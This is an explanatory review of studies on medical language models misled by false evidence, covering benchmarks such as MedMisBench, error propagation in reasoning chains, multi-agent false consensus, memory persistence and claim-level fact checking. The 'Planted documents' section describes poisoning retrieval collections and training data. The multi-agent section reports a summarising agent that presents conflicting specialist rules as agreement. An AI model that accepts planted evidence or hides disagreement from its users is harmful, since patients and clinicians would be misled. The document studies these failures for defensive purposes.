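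A case study suggests how this happens, though it covers only one word, "toaster", in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal activity. The classifier labelled "toaster" as an object at first, but as a treatment after about six mentions in the altered trial reports. This change did not occur when the team scattered the word through unrelated trial sentences, so the medical setting alone did not cause it.

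Mo and colleagues also tried two fixes on two small models. In one, another model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, the small model first answered from memory and was then given that answer alongside the trial reports. Both fixes made the small models more likely to mention the problem in their reasoning, but only slightly more uncertain in their final answers.

A model that answers "higher" has correctly reported what the given studies show, which is what the question asked. Accepting a trial of "blirbex" is reasonable, since a drug approved last month would look just as unfamiliar. Some of the everyday objects are also less absurd in context than they sound. One published response describes "ladder" as starting HIV drugs on the day of the test, and a human reader might also take the word for the name of a programme. Some of the poisons have medical uses too. Arsenic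 trioxide is a standard treatment for one type of leukaemia, and British doctors prescribe heroin, as diamorphine, for severe pain.

None of this excuses reporting a benefit from a toxic dose of heroin without a warning. The model could have summarised the trial accurately and added that the dose is dangerous, but the results show that models hardly ever did both.

### One false sentence in an exam question

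*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses false evidence that is much shorter and more believable. It contains 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. For each wrong option, an AI model wrote one false sentence supporting it, for a total of 48,889 sentences.

They sorted the false sentences by content. The last column gives the share of correct answers that became wrong when the model read one such sentence, averaged over seven models in eleven configurations.

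| False content | Example | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed relationship or order | The antibiotic levofloxacin must come before the confirmatory scan that follows the insertion of a central line (a tube into a large vein) | 53.4% |
| Wrong threshold | Metoprolol suits any heart attack patient whose systolic pressure stays above 90 | 60.9% |
| Misread clue | Fever, flank pain and blood in the urine establish a kidney infection | 50.4% |
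| Irrelevant detail | A recent blister on the eyelid means that the eye has a herpes infection | 20.9% |
| Invented exception | The mother's recent vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics | 64.1% |

Each sentence also appeared as either a plain statement with no source, the patient's own belief or claim, or a statement attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital protocol.

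Mean accuracy was 71.1% on the original questions and 38.0% after a single false sentence was added. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, usually to the option that the false sentence supported. High scores on the original questions gave little protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, fell from 83.5% to 29.9%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 81.3% to 53.0%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 slightly but made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worse, raising the share of correct answers lost from 37.5% to 54.0%.

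In another version of the test, every option came with a sentence supporting it, so the models saw a true statement for the right answer alongside false ones for the wrong answers. Mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions, but the models still changed 18.7% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Judging from the published figures, these changes lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, while the models gained about 11 points on questions they had originally got wrong, presumably because the true sentence gave them the answer. The share of correct answers lost ranged from 4.2% for GPT-5.4 to 52.0% for MedGemma, a model with medical training.

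A false retrieved passage probably does the most damage when it is the only one that addresses the question. If the system returns several independent passages, the model can compare them, though weaker models may not do this well.

### Why false authority works

False claims from an apparent authority did the most damage on average. These are the shares of correct answers that the models lost after one false sentence:

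| Model | No source given | Patient's claim | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.6% | 13.9% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 55.1% | 6.0% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 58.2% | 12.1% | 49.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 75.4% | 38.0% | 80.9% |
| Mean of all eleven configurations | 65.2% | 18.5% | 69.5% |

Attributing a false claim to an authority had surprisingly little effect. On average, a false guideline did only about four points more damage than a similar claim with no source, and GPT-5.4 and Claude did better when the claim came from an authority. The more striking result is that the models easily set aside a patient's claim. This pattern held when the team rotated the three kinds of source among 600 questions and retested three models.

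Part of the explanation may be that a sentence about a patient's belief can be true even when the belief is false. A model can accept "The patient believes that the blister means herpes" and still answer correctly when the blister means nothing of the kind. This is harder when the sentence states the rule as a fact. Medical writing also describes many patients who are mistaken about their illness but contains few false guidelines, so a model has had more training in rejecting patients' beliefs than in rejecting guidelines.

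Zhou and colleagues emphasise the content of the sentences. The most harmful ones supply the rules, thresholds and exceptions that decide what a doctor should do. A hospital may really have an unusual protocol, and nothing in the patient's case would reveal that the one in the prompt is invented. By contrast, a model can often infer from the case that an old blister is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

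Invented rules are hard to recognise, which also makes some of the questions unfair. Zhou and colleagues asked a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to review 89 questions. The panel judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3% of them and that the added sentence was clearly false in only 73.0%. A model that changed its answer on one of the remaining questions may have had a defensible reason.

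The same panel judged how much harm the models' answers could do. In 34 of the 89 cases (38.2%), the answer was wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. The share was 44.6% among questions where the sentence was clearly false. But at least 84% of the answers in this sample were wrong, while the three models that wrote them had overall error rates between 47% and 70% after one false sentence. Wrong answers are therefore overrepresented in the sample, and 38.2% is not the rate of serious harm among all answers. The 38.2% figure also uses the stricter of two reviewers' judgments where they disagreed. Counting only the cases where both reviewers agreed lowers it to 20.2%.

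A warning and web search both helped models keep their correct answers. Warning the three models tested that the added text might be false reduced the share of correct answers they lost by 10 to 14 percentage points, but they still lost between 28.5% and 57.4%. Web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much more on a small set of very hard questions. It abandoned 22 of 27 correct answers without search and 5 of 31 with it. Flash-Lite improved less, from 18 of 23 to 11 of 27. Unlike the warning, search gives a model a second source to compare with the false sentence, but the model still has to judge which is correct.

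### False evidence among true evidence

In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested a system for rare nerve and muscle diseases that writes its answers from a graph of medical facts, each linked to a published source. They added 15 false statements to the evidence, for example by swapping the antibodies typical of two similar diseases. The model gave the correct answer anyway in 12 cases, mixed the false claim with correct knowledge in one, and followed the false claim in two.

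Both failures concerned treatment. One false statement was that corticosteroids speed up muscle damage in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are standard care. The other presented corticosteroids as the first choice for Guillain–Barré syndrome and dismissed immunoglobulin, which works. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models follow retrieved evidence particularly on treatments. This would fit with the invented exceptions in MedMisBench, but two failures are too few to establish a pattern. The 95% interval for the overall failure rate is 4% to 38%.

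Resistance was higher than in MedMisBench, perhaps because the system supplies an average of 181 facts for each case, so most of what the model read was true. The team also reports that all 15 errors were detectable because a clinician could trace each to its source, but no clinician was asked to find them. Only about 37% of the claims in the system's ordinary answers carry a citation in the text, and tracing the rest requires searching the case's stored evidence.

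In the other test, the false evidence concerns the patient. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models case reports one finding at a time, and after each finding the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. For each case they marked the point at which the evidence becomes sufficient:

*t*\* = min{*t* : *C*(*t*) = {*y*\*}}

Here *C*(*t*) is the set of diagnoses still compatible with the first *t* findings and *y*\* is the correct diagnosis, so *t*\* is the smallest number of findings that leaves only *y*\*.

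For each of 318 cases, the team wrote two misleading findings that pointed to the same wrong diagnosis, one weakly and one strongly. When the strong finding appeared early in the case, final accuracy was up to 26.7 percentage points lower than with the weak one. The models still gave the wrong diagnosis a higher probability after seeing all the genuine findings. A misleading finding also had an effect if it arrived after *t*\*, when the models already had enough evidence to rule out the wrong diagnosis.

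This is partly what a good doctor would do, although Feng and colleagues treat it as an error. The point *t*\* was set for the original findings. If a strong new finding then suggests another disease, the diagnosis becomes less certain, and a doctor who ignored the finding would be stubborn. The persistent effect is more troubling than the initial change, although some lasting doubt is reasonable unless a later finding explains the misleading one.

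### Planted documents

Researchers supplied the false statements in these studies, but someone with a commercial or malicious motive could also place a false document where a medical system is likely to retrieve it. A system that searches the open web is more exposed than one with a fixed collection of guidelines, where an attacker would need permission to add a document or the help of a careless editor. False information that enters a system by accident can look the same as an attack. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 report in *Nature* about scientists who invented a disease, which AI systems then told people was real.

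False text can also enter a model's training data. Mo and colleagues cite an experiment in which false medical text making up as little as 0.001% of the training data led to harmful errors. Unlike with a planted document, removing the text from the web later does not remove what the model has learned. If the same falsehood is in both the training data and the retrieved document, a system that looks for conflicts between them will find none.

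A hospital can limit who may add documents to its collection, record where each one came from, and require a second, independent source for any claim that would change a treatment. Web pages that copy the same false claim don't count as independent sources. These precautions make planted documents less likely to reach the model, which matters because the tests above give little reason to think it would reject a well-written one.

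### Should models follow the evidence or question it?

One reason for a model to follow supplied evidence is that retrieval lets people update the information it uses. A hospital, for example, adds a new guideline because it wants the system to stop using the old one. If the model can answer from memory whenever it disagrees with the guideline, the hospital can't correct it. Readers can also inspect a retrieved document, unlike a fact the model recalls. Finally, many true medical findings sound wrong, such as that arsenic can treat leukaemia, so a model that rejected whatever seemed implausible would reject some very useful evidence as well as false claims.

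*FIDES* (2026) presents a method for making models keep to retrieved text. Its tests use passages edited to contradict a fact the model has learned, and the model scores higher when its answer follows the edit. In one case, the model's recalled answer is hydrogen, the edited passage implies helium, and "helium" counts as the faithful answer. This is a good way to test whether a model relies on its documents, but a medical system that followed them this closely would also repeat a misprinted dose.

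The argument for questioning the evidence is that a doctor would question a claim that a toxic dose of heroin improved survival, not repeat it without comment. Retrieved documents can be outdated, about the wrong drug, or planted, and sometimes only the model's memory could reveal this. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, the model corrected 12 of 15 errors from memory.

But a model that questions documents has to judge them by what it recalls, and its recall is weakest for contraindications, rare diseases and new drugs, where it most needs the documents. It could easily replace a new safety warning with the older, more familiar view. The model can doubt a document without overruling it by reporting what the document says, stating that this conflicts with what it recalls, and searching again. But if it raises too many doubts, users will learn to ignore them.

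Bayes' rule shows why both arguments are right about different cases. Let *H* be the claim a document makes and *D* the fact that the document makes it. Then

P(*H* | *D*) / P(not *H* | *D*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*D* | *H*) / P(*D* | not *H*)]

The first ratio on the right is how plausible the claim was beforehand. The second is how much more likely the document is to make the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose this second ratio is 50 for a good guideline. If the model initially gave a new blood-pressure threshold odds of 1 to 4 of being correct, the guideline raises them to 12.5 to 1 in favour, and the model should follow it. If the model initially gave odds of one to a million that toasters lower blood pressure, the odds are still 20,000 to 1 against after the guideline makes that claim. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is hard in practice because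 models are poor at estimating both their own reliability and that of a source.

CLEAR, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to make this judgement explicit. The model answers the question three times: from memory, from a local collection of documents, and from a web search. A verifier then compares the answers, the evidence and the quality of the sources. If the web evidence contradicts an answer on which memory and the local documents agree, two checks guard against opposite mistakes:

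- The **override guard** accepts the web answer only if its evidence addresses the disagreement directly, comes from credible sources, supports the conclusion explicitly and explains why the other answer is worse.
- The **challenge audit** applies when the verifier wants to keep the existing answer. It re-examines that answer if the web evidence makes a plausible and well-supported case against it, since memory and the local documents may both be out of date.

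If the conflict remains, the system searches for evidence on the specific point in dispute and repeats the comparison, up to a fixed limit.

With the small model Qwen-3.5-9B, the best versions of CLEAR beat the strongest competing method on the medical benchmarks NEJM-QA and MedRBench, by 11.3 and 13.7 percentage points respectively. Gains were smaller or absent where the model already answered well from memory. Some of the improvement may come simply from answering three times and searching more. The figures are also somewhat higher than a user should expect, because the best versions were picked after seeing the results.

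The verifier is itself a language model that judges web sources partly by their authority, recency and document type. A false guideline with a recent date and an official tone would look good on all three. The benchmark scores measure accuracy on ordinary questions, so they are weak evidence of whether the override guard would stop such a guideline.

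## How a false premise reaches the answer

Once a model has accepted a false statement, from its memory or from a document, the harm depends on whether later steps repeat it, build on it or never use it.

### New errors, inherited errors and valid inferences

A new error is a false claim that did not appear earlier in the chain of reasoning. An inherited error is a false claim that a step repeats from an earlier one. A step can also draw a valid inference from a false premise. Such a step contains no error of its own, but its conclusion may well be false.

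Zhao and colleagues used this distinction to label reasoning steps for training their error detector, and they published one labelled chain in full. The chain answers a multiple-choice question about which blood flow pattern is characteristic of the leg veins on duplex Doppler, an ultrasound examination that shows the speed and direction of flow. The options are monophasic, biphasic, triphasic and non-phasic. The correct answer is monophasic, but the model chose triphasic. Zhao and colleagues marked steps 5, 6 and 7 as factual errors, which the last column classifies further.

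| Step | What the model wrote | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Doppler ultrasound shows blood flow, leg veins have valves, and the flow has phases | No error marked |
| 5 | The most common pattern in the leg veins is triphasic | New error |
| 6 | The valves cause this triphasic pattern by opening and closing in sequence | Inherited error, plus a new one about the cause |
| 7 | The right option is the one that matches the triphasic pattern seen in the leg veins | Inherited error |

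Triphasic flow is typical of limb arteries, where blood moves forward, briefly backward, and then forward again with each heartbeat. Flow in the leg veins rises and falls mainly with breathing. The model therefore applied a true fact about arteries to veins, much as other models attribute a trial result to the wrong drug. In step 6, it invented a cause for a pattern that does not exist. This explanation might make step 5 more convincing to a reader who was unsure about it.

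The inference in step 7 is sound, since option C follows if the flow is triphasic. The step counts as an error only because it also states that the veins show this pattern. If the model had written "if the flow is triphasic, the answer is C", the step would have counted as correct under the same rule. The number of false steps in a chain therefore depends partly on how the model words its conclusions.

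The first error may also have come earlier, in step 3, where the model wrote that valves give flow in the leg veins its characteristic pattern. That step was labeled correct, but the annotation for step 5 attributes the pattern to breathing and muscle compression. A stricter reader could call step 3 wrong, and it is probably the source of the claim about valves in step 6.

### How often steps are false, and how often it matters

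Zhao and colleagues labelled steps from three sets of questions:

| Questions | Average steps per question | Labelled steps | Steps with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,173 medical exam questions, for training the detector | 3.7 | 4,348 | 26.0% |
| 300 other questions from MedMCQA | 4.9 | 1,483 | 36.4% |
| 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro | 5.9 | 4,257 | 22.1% |

A GPT model wrote the labels. Two graduate students then checked every chain that ended in a wrong answer and 100 of the chains that ended in a right answer. In those 100, they found more than 95% of the labels accurate. The MedMCQA rate of 36.4% is high because the team drew from questions that the model often gets wrong, so it is not typical of medical exams.

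Suppose that each step in the MedMCQA chains had an independent 36.4% chance of being false. For a chain of average length, the chance of at least one false step would be

1 − (1 − 0.364)^4.9 ≈ 0.89

If the 89% of chains with a false step all led to random guesses among four options, and the other 11% all led to the right answer, accuracy would be about 33%. But Qwen2.5-7B answered 57% of the MedMCQA questions correctly.

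This comparison is valid only if both figures come from the same model and the same questions, which is very likely. When Zhao and colleagues later rechecked their detector on Qwen2.5-7B's existing chains, the MedMCQA steps had an error rate of 36.3%, so the labelled chains are almost certainly from this model. The labelled set and the accuracy test each consist of 300 MedMCQA questions that the detector had not seen in training, though Zhao and colleagues do not explicitly say that they are the same 300.

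Clustering explains part of the gap, because steps inherit errors from one another, so false steps tend to collect in the same chains and leave more of the others free of error. But clustering can't easily explain all of it. The model gave 129 wrong answers, and the chains contained 539 false steps. If every false step belonged to a chain with a wrong answer, those chains would average 4.2 false steps each, or about 85% of their length. That share seems too high, since only three of the seven steps in the Doppler chain were false, and opening steps often just restate the question. So some of the right answers probably came from chains that contained false steps.

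An error can be harmless if the answer doesn't depend on it. For example, a model might get the frequency of a disease wrong in a question about its treatment. In other cases the answer does depend on the error and is right only by luck. If the model had written that venous flow is monophasic *because* the valves open in sequence, its answer would have been marked correct despite the false explanation. The flawed chains that still led to right answers in the study by Liévin and colleagues could be of either kind.

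The written steps may also not determine the answer at all. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks and found that corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy about the same. Asking for reasoning did not produce better answers than asking for the answer directly. In the Doppler question, the model may have been likely to answer "triphasic" from the start and then written steps to fit. One could test this by replacing step 5 with a true sentence and letting the model continue. If it still chose "triphasic", the original step 5 probably resulted from the false belief and did not cause the answer.

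False statements in the prompt have a much larger effect than those in the middle of a model's reasoning, as MedMisBench showed and *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) confirms. A model reads the prompt before it has formed an answer, but it may already have settled on one by the middle of its reasoning. That could explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and questions.

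### Why the first visible error is often not the first error

To repair a chain of reasoning, someone has to find where it went wrong. A person who reads from the beginning and stops at the first step that looks false will stop too late if an early mistake sounds plausible and its consequences become obvious only later.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. A 10-year-old boy has recently developed diabetes and needs insulin every day, which points to type 1 diabetes. The question asks what is damaging the insulin-producing cells in his pancreas. The researchers put a deliberate error in the chain of reasoning. Step 2 commits too early to an unsupported claim about the cause. Steps 3 and 4 describe the genes and immune cells involved in type 1 diabetes and look fine. Only step 5 contains an obvious mistake, "furosemide-producing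 beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, while furosemide is a drug that increases urination. A verifier that checked each step against the earlier ones flagged step 5, but the answer key places the error in step 2.

Step 5 looks like a separate new error, because no mistaken theory about the cause of diabetes would lead anyone to conclude that the pancreas makes furosemide. The corruption procedure, from the benchmark *MedPRMBench* (2026), includes an operation that replaces one medical fact with another, and it can alter more than one step. Correcting step 2 alone might therefore leave the furosemide error in step 5.

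An ordinary step-by-step verifier checks whether the question and the earlier steps support the current one. Wang and colleagues propose PRO, a method that also checks whether the current step is a valid basis for the next. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that part of the reasoning chain into smaller pieces and examines it again. It then lists up to five suspected sources of the inconsistency, rewrites each one and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. A language model makes all these judgements without consulting medical documents.

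The team tested PRO on 450 medical chains, half of them intact and half corrupted, and compared it with an ordinary forward check:

| Model doing the checking | First error located, forward check | First error located, PRO | Intact chains accepted, forward check | Intact chains accepted, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 40.0% | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 80.4% | 72.4% |
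| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 42.2% | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 27.1% | 88.4% | 86.7% |

PRO located more of the first errors but still missed well over half, and it rejected more of the intact chains. The extra false alarms are not surprising, since a method that checks in both directions has more chances to flag an error. On school mathematics problems, PRO found the first error in 68% to 81% of the faulty chains. Medical chains are probably harder because a false medical sentence can sound reasonable on its own, while a wrong sum is easy to recalculate.

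A forward check is also less useful for finding the source of an error when the error can pass through more steps before it shows. Wang and colleagues used an arithmetic puzzle whose calculations they could make longer or shorter. From the shortest version to the longest, the forward check's score fell from 99.4% to 46.6% and PRO's from 98.4% to 56.5%.

A verifier's mistakes can spread through a chain in the same way. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which concerns general reasoning, describes a case in which a tool flagged 18 consecutive steps because its verifier wrongly rejected one statement about sums of integers. The verifier had retrieved a similar claim with a different meaning. About 44% of the tool's false alarms were inherited in this way. Someone reviewing a long run of flagged medical steps should therefore start with the earliest and consider that it may be true.

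### Inserting errors on purpose

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, inserted errors into otherwise correct chains of reasoning and measured the effect on a quality score they call trajectory value. Multiplying the numbers in a chain by a random factor between 2 and 10, or deleting important steps, lowered the score by only 4% to 7%. Adding irrelevant steps, or replacing steps with reasoning from another question, lowered it by 27% to 51%. They conclude that reorganising a chain of reasoning harms it more than individual factual errors do.

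That conclusion holds for their score, but it is weak evidence about final answers because the researchers never asked the model to continue reasoning from the altered step. They edited a finished chain and had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, grade it. A chain with a dose ten times too high reads as smoothly as the original, so a grader that scores mostly on coherence will barely penalize it, even though the error could harm a patient.

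The formula makes this clearer. The trajectory value is

*V* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*S*⁺ − *S*⁻)))

where *S*⁺ is a weighted average of six good qualities and *S*⁻ is a weighted average of two bad ones, invented claims and useless steps. Coherence has a weight of 0.30 in *S*⁺, while agreement with the correct answer has a weight of only 0.10. Take a good chain with *S*⁺ − *S*⁻ = 0.8. If its answer changes from right to wrong and nothing else changes, the difference falls to 0.7, and *V* goes from 0.9997 to 0.9991. A completely wrong answer thus costs less than a tenth of one per cent.

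In the same study, 12.4% of about 87,000 real chains fell into a group that Zhu and colleagues call "coherent but wrong". These chains had an average trajectory value of 0.942, although their answers were mostly wrong and over 40% of their claims were invented or unsupported. The team rightly considers this group the hardest to detect.

The position of an error also affected the score. The average was 0.477 when false steps came at the end of a correct chain and 0.540 when they came at the beginning. Early errors could not spread to later steps, as they could in a chain still being written, because the rest of the chain already existed. The grader may have given more weight to the ending.

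### A measure of propagation

A measure of propagation has to compare what happens after an error with what happens when there was none. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedAtlas*, do this with cases that unfold in rounds, as they would in a hospital. The first round might give a patient's history and an X-ray, and the second an MRI scan, with questions about each. Their measure, the error propagation suppression coefficient, is

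EPSC = *A*(error in round 1) / *A*(no error in round 1)

where *A* is the model's average accuracy in round 2. Suppose a model answers 70% of the second-round questions correctly after a perfect first round and 49% after a first round with a mistake. Its EPSC is then 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70. A value near 1 means that accuracy in round 2 hardly differs between the two groups. Xu and colleagues treat values below about 0.7 as a sign of substantial propagation.

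The 11 models they tested ranged from 0.16 for InternVL3-78B to 1.00 for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.78 and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.68.

A low EPSC doesn't prove that one error caused another, because some cases are simply harder. Suppose half the cases are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer in each round, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Each round has one question, and the model forgets everything between rounds, so no error can carry over. Accuracy in round 2 would still be 75% after a right answer and 37.5% after a wrong one, for an EPSC of 0.5, because most wrong answers come from hard cases.

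The measure can also miss propagation. From a second-round question such as "The MRI shows a tear of which ligament?", the model can infer that an MRI was the right test, even if it chose another test in round 1. And because many of the questions are about images, first-round errors often come from misreading a scan rather than from false background knowledge. A fairer test would plant an error in one copy of a case, leave another copy unchanged and compare the model's later answers.

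### False consensus among agents

When several agents play specialists, as in MedAgents, one agent can in principle catch a false premise that another introduced. But the agents often run on the same language model, and each reads the others' output.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases from six such systems. The cases came from three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about medical images. An AI auditor read each discussion as it went along and looked for ten kinds of failure, including these:

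| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats its initial view without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
| The final summary favours a view because of the speaker's role | 28.76% |
| An agent reports an observation that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| The summary ignores a contradiction between agents' reasoning | 5.48% |
| An incorrect majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |

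In one case about a pathology image, an agent mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and concluded that the picture showed an operation. This false premise about the facts of the case did not affect the agent's own answer, which was right. But it misled the other agents, who accepted the description, and the group unanimously agreed on a wrong answer.

Background knowledge can go wrong in the same way. In another case, three specialists all chose option E but gave incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. At most one of these rules can be right, so at least two of the specialists relied on a false one. The agent that wrote the summary described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A doctor who saw only the result would see three specialists in agreement.

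The 98.42% figure includes harmless cases in which an agent repeats a correct view. But repetition means that agreement adds little evidence. If three agents were each right 70% of the time and judged independently, a majority vote would be right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78% of the time. If two of them copied the third, the vote would always be unanimous but still right only 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that discussion improved accuracy for some combinations of model and dataset, but often reduced it where a single model already did well.

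Deference to roles affected 35.30% of the summaries in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. In one case, two specialists kept option A after looking again at a pelvic scan, but the summary gave option B, the answer of the agent labelled a radiologist. That label comes from the prompt, and the agent may know no more about scans than the others. Later rounds may contain harder cases, because systems usually hold another round only when the agents disagree. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that discussions get worse as they continue.

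The percentages are also approximate. Three medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's verdicts, and a majority of them rejected 48 of the 200 verdicts of failure and 6 of the 200 verdicts of no failure.

### Right and wrong hints from a person

A human doctor who joins the discussion could stop a false premise or introduce one. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated both in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. GPT-4.1 played a doctor who questioned a patient, ordered tests and could consult a specialist. The team looked for the turns at which the doctor's working diagnosis changed most, because they expected the system to be easiest to influence there. At one such turn, another copy of GPT-4.1 played a human colleague and suggested a medical specialty and a group of diseases to consider. This copy had access to the right diagnosis and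 gave either a good hint or a bad one.

Without a hint, the doctor reached the right diagnosis in 50% of cases. A correct hint raised this to 56%, or to 60% when it came with an explanation. An incorrect hint lowered it to 48%, with or without an explanation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system is as sensitive to misleading hints as to helpful ones, but the results do not support this. The test appears to have used 50 cases, so the fall from 50% to 48% would be a single case.

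Bad hints lowered accuracy more in 25 cases where the diagnosis had shifted sharply during both the patient interview and the specialist consultation. Accuracy in these cases was 60% without a hint. A bad hint during the patient interview lowered it to 32%, or seven fewer correct diagnoses, while good hints in both phases raised it to as much as 76%. These results show how much a bad hint can do when the diagnosis is already unstable, but they are a poor guide to the average case.

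One transcript shows how a system can resist a misleading hint. The colleague suggested viral encephalitis, a brain infection, for a patient with confusion, fever and stiffness. The doctor agreed that it was worth considering, but noticed that the patient was rigid and sweating and had taken the antipsychotic haloperidol for a long time. These signs fit neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to such drugs, and the doctor kept considering that diagnosis. In this transcript a fact of the case contradicted the hint, but case facts seldom contradict a false general rule.

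Good hints also made the doctor more likely to settle on a diagnosis early and sometimes to skip the specialist, so a doctor who was wrong but confident might face less resistance later. Bad hints led to more tests and more disagreement. No real doctors took part, and a clinician would probably give more specific advice than the name of a specialty.

### Errors that stay in memory

The errors described so far each affect only one case. But some assistants keep a memory between conversations, and a false premise stored there can affect replies long after everyone has forgotten its source. Suppose a patient with myasthenia gravis asks about a urinary infection, and the assistant wrongly replies that ciprofloxacin is safe. The assistant may save this claim as a note. The patient may also take the answer for granted and ask, "How long should I take it?" The error can then enter later replies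 through either the note or the question.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured both routes in simulated conversations about things like a user's plans, preferences and routines. They planted a false statement in the third of 15 turns and tracked it through the remaining 12. They ran each conversation in four versions, with the error entering through memory, the user's next question, both or neither. The versions are identical until the error appears, so comparing them avoids the problem with EPSC. The effect is the share of replies containing the error when it enters by both routes, minus the share when it enters by neither.

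| Model | Ordinary replies, 1 turn later | Ordinary replies, 12 turns later | Direct question about the fact, 1 turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.584 | 0.040 | 0.944 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.642 | 0.067 | 0.767 |

The error had almost disappeared from ordinary replies after 12 turns, partly because the conversation had moved on. It lasted longer in the stored memory, and a direct question could still bring it out after it had stopped appearing in replies. In the example, the patient might talk about sleep and diet for weeks without any sign of a problem, then catch another infection and ask which antibiotic to take.

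How long the error lasted depended on the type of memory. The false statement gradually dropped out when the system rewrote a running summary after every turn, but it stayed when the system saved each exchange as a separate entry. Separate entries are attractive in medicine because they preserve the details of what was said, but they also preserve mistakes.

These figures cover only errors that were already in memory, because Xiao and colleagues discarded the conversations in which the error was not stored. That left 125 of 144 conversations for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. Both models are small, and facts about a user's habits are closer to case facts than to background knowledge. A model may be less likely to store or repeat a false medical rule that conflicts with its training.

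The team also tried to remove the error from Qwen's conversations shortly after planting it. Correcting the conversation but not the memory reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%. Correcting only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and correcting both reduced it by 98.3%. Correcting an answer in the chat would therefore leave most of the problem in place if the false note stayed in memory. The researchers could restore a clean copy of the memory because they had planted the error themselves. A clinic would have to discover the false note, then find every later note that the assistant had based on it.

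## Checking finished answers claim by claim

A system can check a finished answer for false statements before a patient reads it or an assistant saves it to memory. The usual method is to split the answer into claims and compare each one with a source.

### One answer about aspirin

Suppose a parent asks whether a nine-year-old girl with flu can take aspirin, and a model replies: "Aspirin lowers fever by blocking the production of prostaglandins, and doctors recommend it for children with viral infections. It works within 30 minutes. Give it with food to protect her stomach."

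A language model first splits this reply into claims, three of which come from the opening sentence. Some claims lose their context when they are separated, so the model has to restore it. For example, the model rewrites "It works within 30 minutes" as "Aspirin lowers a fever within 30 minutes", because a search for the original sentence could return unrelated passages.

The system then searches for passages on each claim. A verifier decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or contain too little evidence to judge it.

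| Claim | What the search found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin lowers fever | Aspirin reduces fever and pain | Supported |
| Aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins | The same mechanism | Supported |
| Doctors recommend aspirin for children with viral infections | Such children should avoid aspirin because of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver | Contradicted |
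| Aspirin lowers a fever within 30 minutes | Nothing about how fast it works | Insufficient evidence |
| Taking aspirin with food reduces stomach irritation | The same advice | Supported |

Finally, the system corrects the claim about children and withholds the one about 30 minutes. It also has to reread the whole answer, because the advice about food passed the check but makes no sense once the answer says the girl should not take aspirin. If the new answer suggests paracetamol instead, the system has to check that claim too.

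A common summary score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, call it faithfulness and define it as

Faith = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*y*ᵢ = supported]

where *n* is the number of claims, *y*ᵢ is the verdict on claim *i*, and the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. The aspirin answer scores 3/5, or 60%. If the timing claim had also been supported, the score would be 80%, even though the answer would still tell the parent to do something dangerous. The formula gives every claim the same weight, so a high score does not mean that an answer is safe.

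### How finely to split

Splitting an answer into claims can separate a claim from the information needed to judge it. Nobody can check "Option B is the correct answer" without knowing what option B is. Splitting can also hide a false link between two true claims. "This child should avoid aspirin because it lowers fever" gives the wrong reason, but each half is true.

Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, tested whether larger units work better. They took 276 model-written answers from the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, in which medical experts had labelled 5,755 small claims as true or false. Six annotators merged claims that depended on one another, which left 2,524 units called snippets. They labelled each snippet twice, once as a general statement and once for the patient in question.

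The two labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). One example in the annotators' guidelines is the statement that starting clozapine, an antipsychotic, requires a two-week trial. A system that checks only general truth would pass this statement, which may be acceptable in general but wrong for a patient whose schizophrenia has not responded to other drugs and who needs a longer trial.

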